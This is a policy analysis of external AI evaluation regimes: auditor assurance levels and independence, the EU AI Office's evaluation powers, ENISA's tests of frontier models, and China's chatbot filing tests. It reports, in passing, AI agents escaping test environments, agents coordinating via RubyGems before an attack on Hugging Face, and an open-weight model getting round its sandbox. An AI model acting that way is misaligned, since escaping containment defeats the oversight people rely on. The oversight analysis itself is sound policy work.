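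- On what grounds, and for how long, could a company delay or redact a report, and should the report say whether the missing parts affect its conclusions?
- Should evaluators face cooling-off periods, and should individuals rotate?

The AI Office also asks whether a regulator such as itself could grade evaluators. It has already started work on this for ordinary external evaluators under the Code. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October, reports the outcome. Evaluators should know the type of risk they are testing for, be able to run evaluations, and be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants broadly welcomed the proposal, but raised some concerns and suggested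 changes to how the office would score financial and management independence. The office describes its position as provisional.

A published score would help most in cases such as Accenture's. If the criteria count other business with the developer as financial influence, a firm with a large consulting contract should score badly on independence even if its staff are good. The score's effect would depend on whether a low score disqualified an evaluator or only reduced the weight that officials give its findings.

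### Four levels of assurance

Most reports by outsiders do not make clear how far a reader should rely on them. To fix this, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in the founding paper of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. The levels tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to how much access and time the auditor had. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

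| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could say | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, selected documents | In three weeks we found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, unknown models, any deliberate concealment |
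| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, decision and incident records, staff interviews | We repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, authority to examine any process | We see all major training runs, and computing records rule out any others above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with monitoring or hardware |
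| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of sites, several independently selected teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes, but an auditor would need AAL-3 to catch most deliberate deception. AAL-4 is meant for situations with as little trust as arms control, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was achievable no earlier than 2027, and only with heavy investment.

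METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matches AAL-1. SecureBio's four business days with Astra fell well short of that level. METR's embedded pilot at Anthropic is harder to place, because METR had deep access to one small part of the company, and the levels are based on the assumption that depth and breadth increase together.

At AAL-1, an auditor can spot glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents but has to take the company's word for what staff do. Finding a gap between policy and practice requires AAL-2. An Illinois auditor who did only AAL-1 work could therefore certify that the paperwork was consistent, which is much less than the public is likely to understand by "compliance". Under the White House accord, a company that hires its auditor at the end of December could have at most a short AAL-1 review ready for its board committee in January.

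### Can an evaluator afford to displease the developer?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over the people who assess them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An evaluator who complains may not get access to the next model.

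Payment is the most familiar part of the problem. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The $400,000 of model use that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation is within the price range that Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 engagement. Refusing fees removes only part of the incentive, because the evaluator still needs access to the models.

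Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, earn money from a range of clients and observe cooling-off periods when they move between the industry and auditing. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The cost is hardly an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, the threshold that California and New York use for large developers. New York already makes large developers share the running costs of its new office, and a state could fund audits from a similar levy.

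Who chooses the auditor probably matters as much as who pays. A developer that must hire an auditor every year can look for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this, but the terms would help only if every firm used them. Brundage and colleagues specify independently selected teams only at AAL-4. There is a case for extending that requirement to lower levels, because an AAL-1 auditor relies most heavily on the company's own statements and so has the most room to be lenient. An AAL-1 report claims less, but its readers, including the company's customers, may not notice how little it claims.

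Confidentiality terms are harder to fix, because companies have good reasons for some of them. A report on weak security controls would help a thief, and documents shared with an evaluator may later have to be produced in court, which gives companies a reason to share less. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting what a developer may redact and having the evaluator say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. METR did this in its Hugging Face report. But a rule about redactions would not catch what an evaluator left out for fear of putting off other companies, a worry that influenced METR's own drafting. Quarterly reports under a long-term contract might help, since the evaluator's next invitation would depend less on each one.

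Some terms protect the evaluator. In a pilot that MINT describes, Google DeepMind staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company cannot prepare its model for them. Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions under which they disclose how they worked and any conflicts of interest. Outsiders know that SecureBio had only four days because it disclosed this under AEF-1, but the disclosure did not get it more time.

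Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it withdraws access, as financial auditors do when a client refuses them records without good reason. That works where the law requires an annual audit, as it will in Illinois, because the company needs a report from some auditor and a poor one would be on record. It works much less well under a voluntary arrangement, which the company can end. The Code's ban on retaliation is stronger on paper, but an evaluator would struggle to prove that a company had excluded it from the next round as punishment.

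Every remedy is also limited by the small number of people in the field. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had dealings with the companies. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. A cooling-off period long enough to make much difference would exclude some of the best-qualified people.

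Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A state that supervised auditors would need far fewer specialists than one that tested every model. But the field is so small that revoking one firm's accreditation could leave a developer unable to find a qualified replacement in time. Under the EU's Code, a developer that has searched and found none may proceed without one.

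## The EU AI Office's power to evaluate a model itself

The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model even if its developer cannot find a qualified outside evaluator or does not want one. The office can run the evaluation itself or send experts appointed by the European Commission, and a company that refuses them access risks a fine. The office has had this power since 2 August 2026. In the first months, the only formal step it is known to have taken was requesting information, which is a milder measure.

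### From a suspicion to a test

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out the steps from a first suspicion to an order against a company (European Commission, *AI Act Explorer*). The suspicion may come from the office's own reading of a model report or from a business that builds on the model, which has a legal right to complain. It may also come from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts in fields such as capability testing and cyber offence. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

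Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The second ground is useful when a company has not told the Commission how powerful its model is. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that such an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties of Article 55.

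An alert needs a simple majority of the panel (Springflod, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), so at least 31 of the 60 members must support it. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can instead ask the Commission to request information from a company. Neither vote forces the office to act. After an alert, the office "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

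Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a company for the documents that the Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company must supply the information and remains responsible for it even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

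Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after an alert, without requesting documents first. If the panel warned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the office would only have to consult the Board before starting.

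At each stage the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Before an evaluation, the dialogue would cover the company's own tests, safeguards and internal procedures. It is optional, so the office can skip it if the matter is urgent.

### What a company would have to hand over

Article 92 mentions access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have read that narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, makes a narrow reading much harder. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, access may include:

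- an interface for sending queries
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model
- any access that the provider's own employees have

This is the highest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale of access, and the last item is close to what embedded evaluators want. The regulation does not mention a version of the model without safeguards, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a refusal filter would surely do that in a test of dangerous capabilities.

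The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision with a time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the connection, because a company could otherwise supply an interface too slow for testers to complete enough runs. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a company ordered to hand over its weights could object that ordinary queries would have been enough.

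The Commission may also require a company to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the company from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them. But officials testing hacking agents would then need good monitoring of their own.

The Commission can select outside experts through a public call, a standing list that it may set up, or a procurement procedure, or take them directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluation work for the Commission. The company can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

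The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is useful because the field has only a few dozen organisations. For example, an evaluator that tested a model for OpenAI last spring has the experience the Commission needs, but that contract counts against it.

### What can follow

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

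Without an evaluation, the Commission has no clear basis in Article 93 for ordering a company to make a dangerous model safer. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders the model's withdrawal, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. If the company offers during a dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter.

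Fines follow a separate procedure. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The Commission can impose fines for conduct up to five years old. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before any of this, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a first look suggests an infringement. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and does not require the Commission to publish the result.

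### The first requests for information

Mondaq dates the office's first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he could have seen the requests, and 29 August was a Saturday.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which has also caused some confusion about whether the recipients had to answer. Mondaq explains that when the office supervises an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, the company need not answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers models, has no optional version, so the recipients had to answer. Mondaq adds that a provider that ignores a request risks the Act's full fine.

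One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, their use of independent outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

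The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

In October several outlets wrote that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. But the requests Virkkunen described that month covered the same subjects as those of August, and her later account includes only two rounds of requests, in August and November. The October stories were probably about the August round, and "investigation" was too strong a word for it.

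Virkkunen gave that account to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the office was still analysing the replies 11 weeks after it sent the requests. On 6 November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

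There was a second round because, Virkkunen said, the incident reports the companies had filed did not give the Commission a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software platform. OpenAI's agents are said to have used it to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not clear how serious an incident has to be, so OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for not reporting this one.

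Virkkunen also told the journalists that the AI Act requires testing by outside experts. Her claim goes further than Article 55, which does not mention them. Only the Code of Practice requires outside testing, so the difference matters mainly for companies that have not signed it, such as Meta.

Asked what would come next, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her answer strongly suggests that the office had not begun an Article 92 evaluation by 9 November. Mätzler's analysis of 2 December still presents the August requests as the sign that enforcement has started. An evaluation could have begun between those two dates without the public knowing, since the law does not require the Commission to announce one.

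### Models that are still in testing

The incidents that prompted the November questions happened while companies were testing their agents, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, which exempts research before release, applies to such tests. In *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Italian site Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

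No court has ruled on this reading. It looks weakest for the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Even if the courts accept the Commission's view, it covers a model in testing only once that model has got out, so the AI Office could evaluate the model after a break-in but not beforehand to prevent one.

When the office supervises an AI system, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Articles 90 to 93 give it no such powers over models. Officials with an employee's access to a model and its hosting infrastructure could learn a good deal about how a company runs it, but they would have no clear right to ask an engineer why an alert on 27 June did not stop a test.

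### How ENISA got Astra and Mythos

A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September 2026 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and had started testing them. Some press coverage treated this as a use of the AI Office's new powers, although the tests were ENISA's.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with warnings about its hacking ability, and ENISA had access to it about a week later.

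Access to Mythos took far longer, and the French technology site Clubic gives most of the chronology. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could outdo people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, warning that the EU's cybersecurity rules did not suit such tools and asking that ENISA get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, saying the notice was too short. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access, but it did not hand over the model until September.

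The EU waited five months by this count. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months, presumably counting from June. US export-control orders seem to explain part of the delay, and neither a letter from Parliament nor the AI Act could do much about them.

The power to examine a model is in Article 92, while Article 55 sets out what providers must do. Clubic is therefore wrong to call ENISA's access one of the first practical applications of Article 55, which it says lets regulators examine models directly. ENISA's access does not fit Article 92 either. The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission carry out these evaluations, and they get access through a formal decision with a deadline. ENISA is a separate agency. Its job is to help EU institutions and member states withstand cyberattacks and assess new threats,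 as Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes.

Article 92 also cannot have been the basis of the original agreement with Anthropic, because the company agreed in June, when the Commission could not yet enforce the article and had not adopted the regulation on access.

The EU appears to have negotiated for access to the models. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes Brussels as having negotiated for Mythos. Virkkunen said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that the Commission had also been talking to AI companies as part of its wider work on cybersecurity. So ENISA tested both models with their developers' consent, under its ordinary remit.

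The EU's best-known model tests of 2026 resembled British and American testing more than the procedure in the AI Act. Both tests began after the companies had released the models, at least to selected customers. They presumably concentrated on hacking, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. ENISA had no power to demand more than the companies offered.

### Who would do the testing

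An Article 92 evaluation needs people, computing power and a safe place to run the model. The 36 staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit must also read model reports and conduct dialogues. If one thorough evaluation took six people full time, the unit could run six at once, with nobody left for other work. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Information from those channels could help the unit decide what to investigate, which would probably help a small team more than a few extra testers.

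The scientific panel gives the AI Office expertise but not much labour. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code, and Miles Brundage of AVERI among the 60 members. Most members work in academia, and their main task is to advise. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and whether people will still be able to monitor future models.

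The Commission could directly appoint some of the panel's members to an evaluation, which would be its fastest way to get outside experts. If it wanted a specialist firm and had no standing list, it would first have to complete a call or a procurement procedure.

The AI Office still lacks a place of its own to test models. The German trade site etailment, citing a report by Heise, writes that the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission gave no details when asked. Until these environments are ready, the office's power to demand model weights is hard to use, because it would need to store them where they could not be stolen. Officials could test on the company's machines instead, but they would then depend on the company's assurance that the model they were testing was the one it sells. The power was meant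 to reduce that kind of dependence.

The office would also have to contain the agents it tests. These would be the same sort of agents that got out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer, and the office has less experience than either company. If an agent got into somebody else's network during an EU evaluation, it would badly damage the case for state testing.

### Whether an unused power has any effect

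Supporters of the AI Act can argue that the power deters cheating even if it is never used. A company writing its model report knows that officials could later demand the model, repeat a test and fine the company for a false answer. The deterrent is stronger when the fine is larger and detection is more likely. If a company could be fined up to €600 million, and leaving out a bad result would save it a delay worth €60 million, the threat works only if the company puts its chance of paying the full fine above one in ten. The same saving would outweigh California's $1 million fine even if detection were certain.

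Some evidence supports this view. Every company that received the August safety requests answered them. OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week of its release, when the Commission could have demanded access for the AI Office, whereas Anthropic took months to hand over Mythos. But the comparison is weak evidence because the two companies differ, Mythos was available only to selected organisations, and the export-control orders complicated its handover. Clubic notes that the Commission did not say whether political pressure had made any difference.

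In the RubyGems case, however, weeks after the power to fine took effect, OpenAI had still filed no formal report on an incident that the office already knew about. The threat of an evaluation would do little in such a case, because repeating a company's tests does not uncover an incident that it failed to report.

Critics who say the office is too slow have a good case. More than ten weeks passed between its first and second rounds of questions, and OpenAI released a new flagship model in that time. An Article 92 evaluation would also involve consulting the Board, issuing a decision, setting a time limit for access and testing the model, and a court dispute could well follow. By the end, customers might have stopped using the model.

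Some of the slowness may be deliberate. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the office spent its first year on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Companies probably share more in friendly talks than under threat. It would also be unwise to begin with a badly prepared evaluation that a court then annulled.

Still, the deterrent will weaken if companies come to think that the office cannot carry out an evaluation. One modest test, perhaps of a single model's hacking ability with ENISA's help, would do more to prevent that than another round of letters. If the companies' answers to the questions of 6 November prove insufficient, the office will have a ground for evaluating their models. An evaluation would show what the models can do, but most of the November questions were about how many times agents had escaped and what the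 companies did afterwards, and the office needs the companies' records to find that out.

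## Chinese regulators' tests when a service is filed

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first assess the service itself, then file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials test the service before they accept the filing. These tests are routine, whereas the EU's AI Office needs a reason to test a model. Of the four jurisdictions, China is the only one where a company normally has to pass a state test before it can launch. But the tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, and reveal little about what the model could help someone do or what it might do unprompted when given tools and a long task.

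### One chatbot, from application to filing number

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other Chinese central government bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase is vague, but in practice it generally covers every chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a contributor using the pseudonym Bit Wise. The article draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

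Companies file with the cyberspace office of their own province or province-level city. Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, summarises the notice of 30 April 2024 that told Shanghai's providers to send their materials to the city's office. The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the whole procedure in more detail than the national rules do. Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot:

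1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of Guangdong province and receives a filing form.
2. Its staff prepare the documents. These describe the training data, the algorithm and the way the company moderates content, and include the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the company's own test questions.
3. The company assesses the chatbot, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts for officials.
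4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and run a technical safety test. If the chatbot fails, they give feedback, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. If the chatbot passes, the province sends the filing to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. If not, the company has to file again.

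The company must supply one test account with its extra moderation layer switched on and another with it off, so officials can find out whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter. Officials in California and New York have no right to similar access. The second account still doesn't give Chinese officials a helpful-only model, because the model keeps any refusal training it has had.

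A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration. It follows the same steps as filing but doesn't require a safety assessment report, and the company receives a launch number instead of a filing number. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, the procedure was still in use in August 2026 and was open to foreign companies. Many products, each with its own instructions and tools, can therefore run on one filed model without anyone having to write a full assessment of them.

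The procedure also does less to ensure that the version in use is the one that was tested. Article 17 requires providers to update a filing when its details change, but under the national standard for these services, providers do the new safety assessment themselves after an important update. Bit Wise reports that the CAC seems to stay in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

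### Written rules and lawyers' accounts

Article 17 refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a provider files within ten working days of starting a service. It does not mention a test by officials, so anyone who knew only the legal text would expect paperwork after launch. Article 19 provides a better basis for testing, since it requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". Officials must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. A test account would presumably count as technical support, but the article does not make an inspection a condition of launch.

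Lawyers told Bit Wise that China has two parallel filing systems: the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and a newer, much harder one for large models. Under the newer system, a company may have to retrain its model several times before the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is satisfied with how it behaves. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other organisations, but they could not name them. All agreed that the main concern was "content security", meaning whether the chatbot produces politically or legally unacceptable material. The government has not published what officials test, how many questions they ask or what score they require.

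Interviewees disagreed on whether provincial offices test models or only pass documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide explicitly says that the provincial office tests them, which settles the matter for Guangdong. Practice may differ elsewhere, and the lawyers said that procedures kept changing.

Scholars have also disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treated filing more like licensing, because they did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view for companies that launch their own models, since they get a filing number only after two reviews and a test. Zhang's description is closer to the lighter registration process.

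Nobody outside the CAC can tell how strict the tests are, because it publishes only successful filings. It had accepted 190 by August 2024. In May 2024, the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a launch. One lawyer said companies can't really fail, because those that don't pass adjust their models and try again. Another said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models.

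### The company's own assessment

The authorities have published a method for the company's assessment, so it is much better documented than the state's test. The first version of the method was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

Under TC260-003, a company could assess its service itself or hire an outside agency. The assessors recorded whether the service met each provision and attached evidence. A service that missed some requirements could still go forward with the conclusion "partially met" and an explanation. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal assessment all had to sign the report. Officials could then hold these individuals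 responsible for a false report.

A national standard with nearly the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction states that it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. It does not repeat the rule on signatures. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026, confirms that Chinese standards still allow companies to commission outside assessments.

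Some of the companies that have to pass the assessment helped write the standard for it, GB/T 45654-2025. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, alongside universities and government bodies.

The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods (8 risks)
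- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy (7)
- content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical information (2)

The company writes banks of test questions covering these risks, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them. It also checks its training data. The figures below come from the current standard, and TC260-003 has the same thresholds.

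| What the company checks | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by software | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
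| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The company has to test the model's original output, before any filtering, so a model that produces unacceptable answers cannot pass just because a keyword filter catches them.

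The test in the last row of the table keeps companies from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions Chinese politics would fail. In the main test, a chatbot's answers on such subjects must also avoid the 31 risks.

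The thresholds have stayed the same, but the method is now less binding. In TC260-003, the sample sizes and refusal rates were requirements, and a company had to run keyword checks and software classifiers on separate samples of 1,000. GB/T 45654-2025 keeps only the 90% pass mark in the main text. It puts the sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference", and a single sample is enough for the software checks. In a note on its translation of the standard, CSET is unsure how enforceable the stricter parts are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

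A company can also train its model on its own test questions. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again, but it does not require the company to keep a separate set of questions that the model has never seen. A high score could therefore mean that the model has learned to avoid unacceptable answers in general, or only that it has learned the answers to the questions in the bank.

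### What a 90% pass mark can detect

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 88% of all the questions such a bank might contain. The company samples 1,000 questions and needs at least 900 acceptable answers. If the answers are independent, the model averages 880, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10.3. The pass mark is almost two standard deviations higher, so the model passes only about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 92% averages 920, with a standard deviation of about 8.6, and passes about 99% of the time. At exactly 90%, the chance of passing is slightly better than even.

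The test therefore distinguishes very well between models above and below the threshold. The refusal test is less precise because it has only 300 questions. The standard requires models to refuse 95% of the questions they should refuse, but a model that refuses 93% still passes about one time in ten.

A company that assesses itself can take more than one sample. If its model's true rate is 88%, it would need fewer than 40 samples on average to get one that passes, and the standard does not require it to report the others. Officials can use the test account to ask their own questions, which gives them a fresh sample that the company did not choose. A company that reported one lucky result out of 40 would probably fail even a modest test of this kind, provided that officials asked enough questions and used a similar pass mark. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators, so they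 may well use it, but they have not confirmed this.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, with no separate mark for each one. The smaller categories need only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point. The refusal test works the same way. Promotion of terrorism, for example, needs only 20 questions in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 could still refuse up to 96% of the sample, and could pass if it refused nearly everything else. Officials might notice the pattern if they read the answers, but not from the score alone.

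Rare failures affect the result even less. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it. Even if the sample included that answer, one unacceptable answer in 1,000 would give the model a score of 99.9%, well above the 90% pass mark. That pass mark is reasonable for a standard whose 31 risks include tactless remarks about someone's home region, but it would be far too low for instructions on growing a pathogen, which the standard does not list separately.

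### Dangers outside the 31 risks

The general provisions of TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These dangers worry most frontier AI researchers, but TC260-003 set no test or threshold for them. GB/T 45654-2025 leaves out the advice, perhaps because a warning without a test is of little use in a standard.

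A chatbot that wrote malware on request could still lose marks, since one of the 31 risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But the lower score would show only that the chatbot had agreed to help, not whether the malware worked. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would get the same score as a model with none if both refused every question about pathogens, and the standard does not require the elicitation that would tell them apart.

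The filing test is also a poor way to observe behaviour because, as far as the standard describes it, testing means asking questions and grading the answers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have answered 1,000 questions about discrimination and defamation without doing anything alarming. The standard requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, but the assessor only has to look for a technical plan and records of the checks.

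Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI but do not offer it to the mainland public, so some models never go through the filing tests. A Chinese developer could use a model far more capable than its public ones in its own research for a year without filing it. The company might tell officials about the model informally, but the Measures, unlike California's SB 53, do not require reports on internal use.

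The exemption also seems to cover a company that only publishes a model's weights, since the Measures regulate services and a file for download is not obviously a service. Leading Chinese developers release many of their models this way. A developer that also runs a public chatbot on the model must file the chatbot, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals that officials tested. AISI has reported that one of these open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round the restrictions of its test environment.

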